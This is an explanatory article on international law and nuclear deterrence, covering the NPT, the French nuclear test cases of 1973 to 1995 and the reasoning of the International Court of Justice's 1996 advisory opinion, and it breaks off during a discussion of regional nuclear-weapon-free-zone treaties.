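# Non-nuclear states' legal challenges to nuclear deterrence: the 1996 World Court opinion and the 2017 ban treaty

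## Nuclear deterrence, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and how international law binds states

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by showing a credible readiness to respond with nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nearly all other states have renounced them by treaty, and many of those states have argued that international law forbids, or should forbid, the deterrence policy the nine rely on.

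Non-nuclear states have challenged the legality of nuclear deterrence in two main ways. In December 1994 the United Nations General Assembly, where every member has one vote, asked the International Court of Justice in The Hague (often called the World Court) whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court answered in July 1996. In 2017 a large group of non-nuclear states concluded the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty. It has been in force since 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Its members plan to hold their first Review Conference from 30 November to 4 December 2026.

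### How deterrence works

A government that practises nuclear deterrence hopes never to fire its weapons. It wants potential attackers to conclude that they would lose more than they could gain by attacking. Attackers must therefore believe that the weapons would still work after a first strike and that the government would really use them. The judges of the International Court of Justice accepted in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that deterrence is effective only if the intention to use the weapons is credible.

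Because deterrence requires a credible threat to use nuclear weapons, it raises legal questions even in peacetime. The UN Charter prohibits threatening force against another state as well as using it, apart from cases such as self-defence. The Court reasoned that the legality of a threat depends on the legality of the use threatened. A declared readiness to use force to take another state's territory, for example, is illegal because using force for that purpose would be illegal. No state in the proceedings, including those that defended deterrence, claimed a right to threaten what it could not lawfully do. A government therefore cannot easily avoid the legal question by saying that its weapons exist only to deter. Unless its policy is a bluff, it is prepared to use them in some circumstances, and someone can ask whether that use would be lawful.

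Some states went further and told the Court that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. The judges agreed that possession may justify inferring that a state is prepared to use them, but held that whether this is a prohibited threat depends on the use the state has in mind.

Umbrella states, such as Japan, South Korea and the NATO members without nuclear weapons, rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence. This kind of deterrence is harder to make credible, because the ally must persuade an adversary that it would risk nuclear retaliation to defend another country's territory. Official pledges reflect these alliances. In April 1995 the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China each promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All but China made an exception for an attack on themselves, their forces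 or their allies by a non-nuclear state acting together with a nuclear one. Umbrella states have also tended to side with their protectors in legal disputes. Germany and the Netherlands, for example, were among the governments that gave the Court reasons not to answer the Assembly's question.

Most states neither have nuclear weapons nor are protected by an ally's, but a nuclear war between others could still reach them. The International Court of Justice described the destructive power of the weapons as impossible to contain in space or time. On the material before it, radiation would affect health, farming and natural resources over a very wide area, and could cause genetic defects and illness in later generations. The law of neutrality has traditionally protected a country that stays out of a war from invading armies and attacks on its ships. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, argued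 that this law also covers damage that crosses the border when one belligerent uses a weapon on another's soil. Evidence about famine and nuclear accidents, most of it prominent only after 2010, later widened the argument. Defenders of deterrence can answer that the risk is worth running because outsiders also benefit if the policy prevents wars between great powers, but those outsiders would still be exposed to the risk.

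### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It has about 190 parties, divided into nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that definition: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state must join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons. The other four of the world's nine nuclear-armed states are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

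The two classes exchange different promises:

| Article | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, nor help a non-nuclear state to make or acquire them |
| II | Non-nuclear members | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Non-nuclear members | To accept inspection arrangements ("safeguards") agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency |
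| IV | All members | To facilitate exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy |
| VI | All members | To pursue negotiations on ending the arms race and on disarmament |

Most of the legal argument in later decades relies on Article VI. In it, each party promises to negotiate in good faith on "effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament. Each also promises to negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament, with strict international controls. General and complete disarmament extends beyond nuclear weapons.

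The duty to negotiate falls on every party, including those with no nuclear weapons, but it may not require them to conclude the negotiations. The only timing given, "at an early date", applies to ending the arms race rather than to disarmament. The treaty also creates no body to check whether the five nuclear-weapon states are complying. By contrast, Article III set deadlines for safeguards agreements. The original non-nuclear members had to open talks within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and have the resulting agreement in force no more than eighteen months after those talks began.

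The NPT does not expressly grant the five nuclear-weapon states a right to keep their arsenals. Article I forbids them to transfer the weapons, Article II does not apply to them, and the preamble includes the elimination of existing stockpiles among the treaty's aims. Governments that defended the legality of some nuclear use told the International Court of Justice that the NPT had nonetheless accepted possession by the five, and that accepting possession amounts to recognising that the weapons may be used in some circumstances. Their opponents saw the NPT and other arms-control treaties as signs of an emerging rule against all use.

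The non-nuclear majority cannot amend the treaty on its own. Article VIII requires the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. A state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but a state that leaves in protest at the slow pace of disarmament also gives up whatever claim it had under Article VI. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, giving up the option of letting it lapse after a further fixed term. A dissatisfied member can raise its complaint at the treaty's periodic review conferences, but beyond that it has to look to other law or another forum.

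### How a rule comes to bind a state

There is no world legislature. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on nuclear weapons for decades, but these do not by themselves bind states. States come under legal obligations mainly through treaties and custom.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and they must carry it out in good faith. If a hundred governments agree in a treaty that nuclear weapons are illegal, a government that has not joined has no duty under that treaty.

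Customary law is unwritten and binds all states, with a narrow exception. In 2012 the International Law Commission, a UN body that works on codifying international law, began work on how to identify customary law. The resulting *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (United Nations, 2018) states that a customary rule exists only where there is a general practice among states and states accept that practice as law. Lawyers call the second element *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires, permits or forbids the conduct in question.

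A regular practice among states can be mere habit or law, depending on why states follow it. In diplomacy, for example, governments commonly roll out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, but nobody thinks the law requires it, and a host that left it out would at most be rude. Governments also refrain from prosecuting foreign ambassadors, and this immunity is law because they think they are legally required to respect it. A government that put an ambassador on trial without his home state's consent would face a legal complaint.

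Customary prohibitions are hard to prove because the relevant practice consists of states not doing something. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that could reflect either a belief that use is unlawful or caution and the absence of an occasion. The United Nations commentary notes that disputes over prohibitive rules tend to depend on whether states accept that the law requires their inaction. Evidence of that acceptance can come from official statements, legal opinions, diplomatic letters, court pleadings, and conduct when voting on resolutions. The practice must be widespread and close to uniform, though some breaches are tolerable and no fixed number of years has to pass. Acceptance need not be unanimous, but it has to be broad and representative, with little or no objection.

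If states fail to react over time to another state's practice, a court may also treat their silence as acceptance that the practice is lawful. Lawyers call this acquiescence. The circumstances must have called for a reaction, usually because the practice harmed the silent state's rights or interests, and that state must have known of the practice and had the time and ability to respond. Protest therefore has legal value even when it has no practical effect, because it keeps others from inferring that the state agrees.

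A treaty can matter to states outside it because it may record an existing customary rule, help one that is still forming to become established, or in time give rise to a new one. But the treaty text alone is never enough to establish a customary rule, and anyone asserting one must still show state practice and *opinio juris*. A state that objects openly and consistently to a new customary rule while it forms is not bound by it, a narrow exception known as the persistent objector rule.

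### Suing a state and asking for an opinion

The International Court of Justice has fifteen judges and two functions. One is to decide contentious cases, in which one state sues another and the judgment binds both. Individuals, companies and campaign groups cannot bring such cases. The Court explains on its website that both states must have accepted its jurisdiction, because states are sovereign and free to choose how to resolve their disputes. They can accept it by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court, or by making a general declaration that recognises the Court's jurisdiction towards other states that have made one. Such declarations may contain reservations that exclude whole categories of dispute. More than 300 treaties contain a clause that sends disputes to the Court, but the NPT does not. A non-nuclear member that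 believes one of the five nuclear-weapon states has broken Article VI therefore has no automatic right to sue it there.

An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question. States cannot request one, but Article 96 of the UN Charter (*Chapter XIV*) allows the General Assembly and the Security Council to ask about "any legal question". Other UN organs and specialized agencies need the Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. The Court declined to answer the World Health Organization's own question about nuclear weapons because it fell outside that scope.

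The advisory route appeals to states without nuclear weapons because the nuclear-armed states cannot block a majority in the General Assembly. In other settings they can protect themselves, since five of them have a veto in the Security Council and they can refuse to appear as defendants in court. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that it would not consider the political history of a request or how the votes on it had divided. It also rejected the complaint that the question was too abstract, because an advisory opinion is meant to give legal advice to the body that asked and does not require a specific dispute. The opinion is not binding, however, and the requesting body usually decides what effect to give it. The judges may only state existing law and may not make new law.

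### Two meanings of consent

Arguments on both sides of these disputes involve consent, but in different senses. The first is a state's consent to be bound by a rule. Several governments objected before the Court to the word "permitted" in the Assembly's question because it suggested that a state needs permission. They argued that international law rests on sovereignty and consent, so a state is free to threaten or use nuclear weapons unless somebody can show a prohibition that binds it. They relied on the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which the Court's predecessor held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. They also cited the 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, in which the Court said that only rules a state has accepted can limit its level of armaments. Other governments replied that the 1986 remark concerned having weapons, not threatening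 or using them.

The second meaning of consent is a people's agreement to be exposed to a risk. Someone living in Nauru, or in a nuclear-armed state, may face radiation, hunger or worse from a war over which they had no say. Critics of deterrence hold that those who impose so grave a danger on others owe them a say in whether to accept it. International law has no general procedure by which a population could give or refuse this kind of consent. It does have rules that protect outsiders without requiring their consent, such as neutrality and a state's duty to ensure that activities under its control respect the environment of other states. The Court recognised this environmental duty as part of international law in 1996.

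Nuclear-armed states appeal to the consent of states to legal rules, while their critics appeal to the consent of the people exposed to the danger. If no rule prohibits nuclear weapons, a state can claim that it is free to keep them, but people who never agreed to the danger still have a grievance. Both positions can be correct, because a government may break no treaty by keeping its arsenal, yet this doesn't show that the people within reach of the fallout have accepted it.

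The two meanings are hard to separate in the case of the NPT. By joining a treaty that left five others with nuclear weapons, some 185 governments may seem to have accepted the danger on behalf of their peoples. They can reply that they accepted it for a time, in return for Article VI. It is also doubtful how far any government can accept such a danger for the people it governs, let alone for the later generations whom the Court counted among the possible victims.

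## Early objections: the fallout cases and the request to the Court, 1961 to 1995

On 24 November 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1653, the *Declaration on the prohibition of the use of nuclear and thermo-nuclear weapons*, which stated that any use of nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter and be a crime against mankind. The vote was 55 in favour and 20 against, with 26 abstentions. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and eight of their NATO allies voted against. Australia and New Zealand also voted against, though both sued France over its nuclear tests twelve years later. The Soviet Union and Japan voted in favour.

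Ethiopia and other African and Asian states had proposed Resolution 1653, which dealt with the use of nuclear weapons in war. Earlier that month, the General Assembly had called for a treaty against all test explosions in *The urgent need for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons tests*. One of the reasons the Assembly gave in Resolution 1653 was that nuclear war would be directed "also against mankind in general", because peoples not involved in it would suffer its effects. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to find out whether governments would attend a conference to sign a convention against the use of nuclear weapons.

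In the UN General Assembly's *1063rd Plenary Meeting* (1961), the nuclear-armed states objected on legal and practical grounds. Arthur Dean, for the United States, said it was simply untrue that using nuclear weapons was contrary to the Charter, which permits self-defence and mentions no particular weapon. He said the Assembly could not amend the Charter by resolution, and he complained that the text offered no safeguards against a state that ignored it. Joseph Godber, for the United Kingdom, said that states would use nuclear weapons in self-defence for as long as they had them, so the answer was verified disarmament.

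Godber also called the Soviet vote hypocritical. Two months earlier the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told the *New York Times* that a side losing a war would undoubtedly use its nuclear bombs. The Soviet delegate replied that his government was ready to sign a convention banning their use. The exchange weakened any claim that the declaration reflected customary law, because three nuclear powers had openly denied that the rule existed and the fourth had voted for it while its leader predicted that states would break it. The Assembly repeated the declaration in six more resolutions between 1978 and 1991, but this did not resolve the difficulty.

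### The no-harm rule and the claim to consent

Nuclear tests gave non-nuclear states a more concrete complaint, because fallout was already landing on them. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed in a 1963 treaty to stop atmospheric testing. France did not join, and in 1966 it began exploding nuclear devices above French Polynesia, mostly at Mururoa atoll, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland.

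Complaints of this kind draw on the no-harm rule, under which a state must ensure that activities under its control do not seriously damage other states. Lawyers usually trace the rule to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or allow its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. They required clear and convincing evidence of the injury. A state that relies on the rule therefore normally has to show serious harm and its source, not just that something drifted across its border.

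The General Assembly had applied a similar idea to radiation in October 1961. Its resolution 1629, which it cited a month later, declared that states bear responsibility for actions that might harm present and future generations abroad by raising fallout levels. Because it covered actions that "might" cause harm, the resolution required less proof than the smelter arbitrators had.

Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice on 9 May 1973. The Court's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973) sets out Australia's claims, which went beyond the no-harm rule. Australia said that it and all other states had a right to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests by anyone, and that contaminating the high seas infringed the freedom of ships and aircraft there. It also argued that fallout reaching its land and airspace "without Australia's consent" violated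 its sovereignty and its right to decide "whether Australia and its people shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources".

The appeal to consent helped Australia because damage was hard to prove. France pointed out that Australia's own National Radiation Advisory Committee had concluded in its reports from 1967 to 1972 that the fallout did not endanger Australians' health. France argued that without ascertained damage, its tests broke no rule. If Australia meant that no state may exceed some threshold of atomic pollution, France could not see which rule set it. On Australia's sovereignty claim, however, fallout it had not consented to would infringe its rights even if the dose was harmless, much as a trespasser infringes a landowner's rights without breaking anything.

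Sovereignty could also be used as an argument against Australia. Judge Ignacio-Pinto, who thought the Court should not have granted interim measures, noted that France was testing on its own territory and asked whether Australia's will alone could deprive France of the right to do so. The objection is serious because smoke, dust and polluted water constantly cross borders, and a right to refuse all of it would give every state a veto over much of its neighbours' industry.

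New Zealand made an argument that did not require it to prove an injury or claim a veto over everything that crosses its border. It told the International Court of Justice, in *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1973), that international radiation authorities treat any exposure as possibly harmful and accept additional artificial exposure only if a benefit justifies it. New Zealanders received the fallout but no compensating benefit. On this reasoning, a government can ask the state that creates a risk to justify it to the people who bear it. France answered that it had taken every precaution and that fears of long-term effects were conjecture.

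### Interim orders and a case without a ruling

France refused to take part, arguing that the Court was "manifestly not competent" because France's 1966 acceptance of its jurisdiction excluded disputes connected with national defence. Australia and New Zealand relied instead on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which France said had lapsed with the League of Nations.

The judges could order temporary protection without settling that question. They needed only a basis for jurisdiction that appeared sound at first sight and a risk of irreparable damage to the rights in dispute. On 22 June 1973 they found both, by 8 votes to 6 in each of the Australian and New Zealand cases. The International Court of Justice observed that reports by the UN's scientific committee on radiation did not exclude the possibility that fallout might cause Australia irreparable damage. Until a final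 decision, the Court told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the territory of Australia, New Zealand, or the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau, for which New Zealand spoke. The judges declined to protect the wider rights the two governments had claimed, such as freedom from all atmospheric tests.

France carried out two more series of atmospheric tests, in the summers of 1973 and 1974. Australia reported new fallout and accused France of a clear and deliberate breach of the order. Meanwhile, French officials had begun to say that the 1974 series would be the last above ground. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing said so at a press conference in July 1974, and in October his defence minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975.

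These statements ended the litigation. Australia had requested a declaration that further tests were unlawful and an order stopping them. In its judgment of 20 December, the majority of the International Court of Justice (1974) treated the declaration as only a means to the order, since Australia had said repeatedly that it would welcome a firm assurance that the tests would end. It then held that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even if no other state replies or accepts. It found that the French statements met that test and legally obliged France to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The dispute was therefore over, and the Court had nothing left to decide. The vote was 9 to 6, and New Zealand's case ended the same way on the same day.

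Australia had interpreted the French statements differently. Its attorney-general had told the Senate in September that France was still reserving the right to test in the atmosphere. The judges replied that they had to form their own view of what France intended.

The judgment did not decide whether the tests were legal or whether France needed Australia's consent. France was bound only by its own promise, which it could make without admitting that anyone had a right to be free of its fallout. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the end of atmospheric testing. The French president's office attributed the change to the stage the weapons programme had reached. Judge Forster, who voted with the majority, saw the move underground as a technical step that was due anyway. But France made the promise while it was being sued and after years of protest in the region, so the official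 explanation may be incomplete.

Judge Gros, another member of the majority, noted that Australian diplomatic notes from 1963 to the end of 1972 had expressed regret and deep concern about the tests but had never called them unlawful. That changed in January 1973, after the Labor Party won an election. In his view, an electoral programme could not undo ten years in which Australian governments had treated the tests as unwelcome but lawful. Australia had also hosted British atmospheric tests in the 1950s. A state that wants its objections to count in law is safer making them early and in legal terms.

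### New Zealand returns to the Court in 1995

The 1974 judgments allowed each applicant to return to the Court if the basis of the judgment were "affected", and New Zealand tried to do so two decades later. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 22 September 1995* (1995) recounts that on 13 June 1995 the French president announced a final series of eight underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific. New Zealand filed its request on 21 August and argued that underground tests could also contaminate the sea. Australia, Samoa, Solomon Islands, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia asked to intervene.

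The Court dismissed the request on 22 September. The earlier case had concerned atmospheric tests and France's promise to stop them, so only a return to atmospheric testing could reopen it. The vote was 12 to 3, Andrew Kelly reported for Reuters. New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, said the decision was purely technical and had no bearing on the merits of French testing. He was right about its scope, but after 22 years New Zealand still had no ruling on whether another state could expose its people to fallout.

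### The World Court Project

By then a different approach was well under way. The World Court Project campaigned for an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which the Court could give without any nuclear-armed state accepting its jurisdiction. In the Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026), one of the campaigners credits four organisations with leading the project: the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms, the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy and the International Peace Bureau. The campaigners had to persuade governments to put the question to the Court through a UN body.

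They succeeded first at the World Health Organization (WHO). On 14 May 1993 its assembly of member states voted to ask the Court whether, in view of the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution. In July 1996 the Court refused to answer, by 11 votes to 3. The judges reasoned that the WHO can study the health effects of nuclear weapons and help to treat the victims whether or not the use was lawful, so the question of legality fell outside the scope of its work. They also concluded that questions about the use of force and the regulation of weapons belonged to the United Nations itself.

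Nuclear-armed states had made the same objection in their written statements on the WHO's request, well before the Court ruled, and this encouraged supporters to seek a second request from a body with wider powers. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, had considered asking through the General Assembly in the autumn of 1993 but did not press the matter until the following year. On 15 December 1994 the Assembly adopted resolution 49/75 K, which asked the Court "urgently" whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The WHO had asked only about use, so the addition of threats extended the question to deterrence.

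The resolution passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, and 26 members did not vote. About 42 per cent of the UN's members voted for it, compared with 53 per cent for resolution 1653 in 1961. The two votes are not strictly comparable, because a government could believe that nuclear use was illegal and still think it unwise to ask a court.

### The hearings of October and November 1995

Twenty-eight states filed written statements, and 22 spoke at the International Court of Justice's public hearings in The Hague between 30 October and 15 November 1995. The hearings, which also covered the WHO's question, opened less than six weeks after New Zealand lost its case. The speakers included New Zealand and four of the five Pacific states that had tried to join that case. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France took part in both stages, but China took part in neither.

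The Marshall Islands brought Lijon Eknilang, a member of the local government council of Rongelap Atoll, as a witness. She had been a child on Rongelap in March 1954, when fallout from Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, drifted over the island. The Marshall Islands were then a UN trust territory under American administration. She told the judges about the powder that fell on the islanders, the burns and sickness that followed, and the miscarriages and severely deformed babies of later years. She had suffered several miscarriages herself. Her testimony gave the Court a first-hand account of what fallout can do to people who were not the target of a weapon, although it concerned a test rather than an act of war and could not establish what caused each illness.

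Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, made one of the broadest legal claims. He argued that nuclear weapons are so destructive that using or threatening to use them violates basic principles of humanity. Possessing them was therefore also unlawful, he said, although the states that had them could take a reasonable time to disarm. Australia was an American ally and had voted against resolution 1653. Other opponents relied on specific bodies of law, including the human right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life, the Genocide Convention, the old ban on poisoned weapons and rules protecting the environment.

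Japan's delegation was divided. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who were part of it, told the Court that using nuclear weapons violated international law. The government, which relies on American nuclear protection, had said that the mayors did not necessarily speak for it beyond the facts. The government's diplomat said only that nuclear use is contrary to the spirit of humanity on which international law rests.

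The United States urged the Court not to answer. It called the question vague and abstract, and said that an opinion would give the Assembly no practical help and might undermine progress in negotiations. The United Kingdom and France also asked the judges to decline, on similar grounds. Negotiations were active in 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had just extended it indefinitely and talks on a complete test ban were in progress. Some of the states opposed to an opinion added that the Court would be making law rather than stating it, because governments had never agreed to a prohibition. Others questioned whether the Assembly could ask about a subject unrelated to its own work. That argument was weak, as the Assembly had been debating nuclear weapons for decades.

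The British government also argued the merits in case the judges did answer, much as Dean had in 1961. It said that international law did not ban nuclear weapons as such, so a court would have to judge each use by the ordinary rules on self-defence and the conduct of war. Some uses might be lawful under those rules, because a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a sparsely populated area, could kill comparatively few civilians. Opponents doubted that a nuclear war would stay within such limits.

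The Court decided to answer the Assembly. One of its fifteen judges, Andrés Aguilar Mawdsley of Venezuela, had died, which left an even number to vote on the opinion.

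## What the International Court of Justice decided in 1996

The Court gave its advisory opinion on 8 July 1996. Thirteen of the fourteen judges voted to answer the Assembly's question, and Shigeru Oda of Japan voted against. The last of the opinion's 105 numbered paragraphs contains six replies, lettered A to F, each with its own vote. In paragraph 104 the judges warned that the replies rest on all the reasoning in the preceding paragraphs. Reply E, the most disputed, is hard to understand without that reasoning.

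### Why the Court agreed to answer

In paragraphs 10 to 13, the International Court of Justice considered whether it had the power to answer the UN General Assembly's question. The judges saw no need to decide whether the Assembly may ask only about its own work, because the UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss disarmament and encourage the development of international law. They also held that whether conduct complies with legal rules is a legal question, however political its background.

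The Court may refuse a question it has the power to answer, but by long practice it does so only for "compelling reasons", and it had never found any. In paragraphs 15 to 18 the judges rejected the reasons the United States and others had offered. They had heard opposite predictions about whether an opinion would harm disarmament talks, and saw no way to choose between them. They denied that they would be making law, though they acknowledged that stating the law sometimes means noting its general trend. Some governments feared that an abstract question would lead to speculation, but the judges replied that they did not need to write "scenarios", study types of nuclear weapon or evaluate disputed technical evidence.

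That decision limited what the judges could conclude. Whether a small nuclear strike can spare civilians depends partly on the weapon, the target and the enemy's likely response, and the judges later said they lacked the facts to decide the point. They had already cautioned, in paragraph 19, that they might not be able to answer the question completely, even though they had agreed to answer it.

In paragraphs 20 to 22, the Court set aside the argument about the word "permitted" in the General Assembly's question, and with it the claim drawn from the 1927 judgment, known as the Lotus principle. None of the nuclear-armed states in the proceedings disputed that humanitarian law limited what they could do, so the judges did not think it mattered which side had to prove its case.

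### Human rights, genocide and the environment

Opponents of nuclear weapons had relied on several bodies of law that do not mention such weapons. In paragraphs 24 to 34 of the opinion, the judges explained why none of these settled the matter.

The judges began with the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life, in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Some states argued that this right applies only in peacetime. The judges disagreed, but held that in war the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. For example, a soldier who shoots an enemy soldier in battle does not normally violate the right to life. Nobody could therefore tell from the Covenant alone whether a nuclear strike would violate it.

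Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. Some states argued that a court could infer this intent from an attacker's disregard of the well-known effects of nuclear weapons. The judges replied that whether a court could do so would depend on the circumstances of each case. A government that expected to kill millions of people while attacking missile bases might not have the intent the Genocide Convention requires.

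The environmental argument was more promising, because the Court recognised that states have a duty to respect each other's environment. Opponents of nuclear weapons also cited Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, which prohibits methods of warfare expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. Other governments answered that the environmental treaties were meant mainly for peacetime, or that the Protocol did not bind them.

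In paragraph 30 the judges asked whether states had intended these treaties to impose "total restraint" during war. They concluded that the treaties could not have been meant to deprive a state of its right of self-defence. But they said a state must consider environmental damage when it judges whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. The judges called the Protocol's rules powerful constraints, but only on the states that had accepted them. A bystander country could therefore argue that an attacker had to weigh the damage to the bystander's land and water, but it could not argue that this damage alone made the attack illegal.

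The Court mainly applied two bodies of law: the UN Charter's rules on when states may use force, and the law of armed conflict on how they may fight. It also considered treaties specifically about nuclear weapons.

### The weapons' effects and later generations

Before applying this law, the judges described what sets nuclear weapons apart. In paragraph 35 they wrote that the weapons could destroy "all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". According to the material before them, the blast and heat were vastly more powerful than those of other weapons, and the radiation was unique to nuclear weapons. The dangers they listed for future generations included damage to food and marine ecosystems.

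In paragraph 36, the Court said it was "imperative" to consider these facts about nuclear weapons, including their ability to harm future generations, when applying the UN Charter and humanitarian law. It did not announce a separate right for people not yet born, but treated harm to them as part of the harm that existing rules require states to consider.

### Self-defence and the risk of escalation

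Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the use of force, and Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence against an armed attack. Neither article mentions particular weapons. The Court added in paragraph 39 that a good cause cannot make an illegal weapon lawful. If some other rule banned nuclear weapons outright, even a victim of aggression could not lawfully use them.

Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the attack. A state that answered a border skirmish by destroying the other side's army with nuclear weapons would plainly fail this test. But the judges thought proportionality might not rule out nuclear weapons in every case of self-defence. They said in paragraph 42 that a proportionate response must also comply with humanitarian law, which governs how a state fights rather than whether its resort to force is justified.

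Some states argued that no nuclear response could ever be proportionate, because one nuclear strike would probably provoke others and end in devastation. In paragraph 43 the judges declined to quantify that risk or to ask whether any tactical nuclear weapon (one meant for use on a battlefield) was precise enough to limit it. They said only that a state that believes a nuclear response can be proportionate must bear these "profound risks" in mind.

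The judges had some reason for restraint, since the probability of escalation depends on decisions an adversary has not yet made, and a court has no established method for estimating it. But by declining to estimate it, they left that to the government preparing to fire, and gave the people who would suffer from a wrong estimate no legal limit to rely on.

Article 51 also requires a state to report immediately its acts of self-defence to the UN Security Council. This requirement would do little to restrain the five permanent members, since each can veto the Council's response.

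Another possible justification is reprisal, an otherwise illegal act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. The Court noted in paragraph 46 that armed reprisals in peacetime are considered unlawful. It did not decide whether a state may carry out nuclear reprisals during a war, saying only that any such right would be subject to proportionality. The omission matters because retaliation for a nuclear attack is central to many deterrence policies.

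### When a nuclear threat is unlawful

Paragraphs 47 and 48 of the opinion apply the UN Charter to deterrence through the rule that threatening force is lawful only if using it would be. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, notes in *Law, Targeting and Nuclear Operations* (Nautilus Institute) that the Charter's prohibition on the threat or use of force is also customary law. It therefore binds every state and covers nuclear threats like any others.

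A threat of force breaks the Charter if the force would be directed against another state's territory or political independence, or against the purposes of the United Nations. A threat to use force in defence also breaks it if that force would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate. In paragraph 78, the Court extended the rule to humanitarian law, so if destroying a city would be illegal, threatening to destroy it is illegal too. The threat remains illegal even if, as supporters of deterrence can argue, it prevents war.

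The rule applies most clearly to nuclear threats made to coerce, because a state may not threaten force to make another country follow a particular political or economic course. In the European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* (2026), Jana Baldus applies the link between threat and use to Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine and to remarks by Donald Trump about the war in Iran. She argues that it leaves little room for the threats some leaders now routinely make. Her argument is persuasive for threats meant to extract concessions, but less so for a warning that a state will use nuclear weapons to defend its own existence, because the Court did not decide whether that would be lawful.

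The rule does not outlaw deterrence as a whole, and it is hard to apply because governments are often deliberately vague about how they intend to use their weapons. The Korea Times' *Nuclear weapons law and Korea's conundrum* (2026) asks whether North Korean drills that simulate nuclear strikes on military targets in the South are unlawful threats, and whether visits to the peninsula by nuclear-capable American bombers and submarines are too. Under the Court's test, a lawyer could not answer either question without knowing what attack the weapons were meant to respond to, and how.

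In paragraph 67 the judges said they did not intend to pronounce on "the policy of deterrence", but they treated it as evidence of what states believe the law to be. Some states' long adherence to deterrence helped persuade the Court that no customary ban existed, and the judges cited the policy again when they explained their doubt about cases of national survival. The policy thus gave the nuclear-armed states some legal benefit, even though the Court had not judged whether it was legal.

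### No general ban in treaties

The judges next looked for a rule specifically about nuclear weapons. They found none that authorised the use of these weapons, but held in paragraph 52 that states do not need authorisation, because states outlaw particular weapons by prohibiting them. The judges therefore searched the existing treaties for a prohibition in paragraphs 53 to 63.

Some states pointed to bans on poison and poisonous gas in agreements of 1899, 1907 and 1925, which could arguably cover radiation. The judges replied that states had always understood the bans to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate, and had never applied them to nuclear weapons. They also noted that states had outlawed biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 through separate treaties, but no such treaty existed for nuclear weapons.

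Other agreements restricted the testing, acquisition or placement of nuclear weapons. The Court said these could be seen as "foreshadowing a future general prohibition", but did not amount to one.

Two regional treaties came closer to banning the use of nuclear weapons. The Treaty of Tlatelolco created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America in 1967, and the Treaty of Rarotonga did the same in the South Pacific in 1985. Each has a protocol in which outside nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. All five nuclear-weapon states ratified the Latin American protocol, but several attached conditions. The United Kingdom said it would be free to reconsider if a member of the zone committed aggression with a nuclear-weapon state's support. France said its promise did not limit its right of self-defence.

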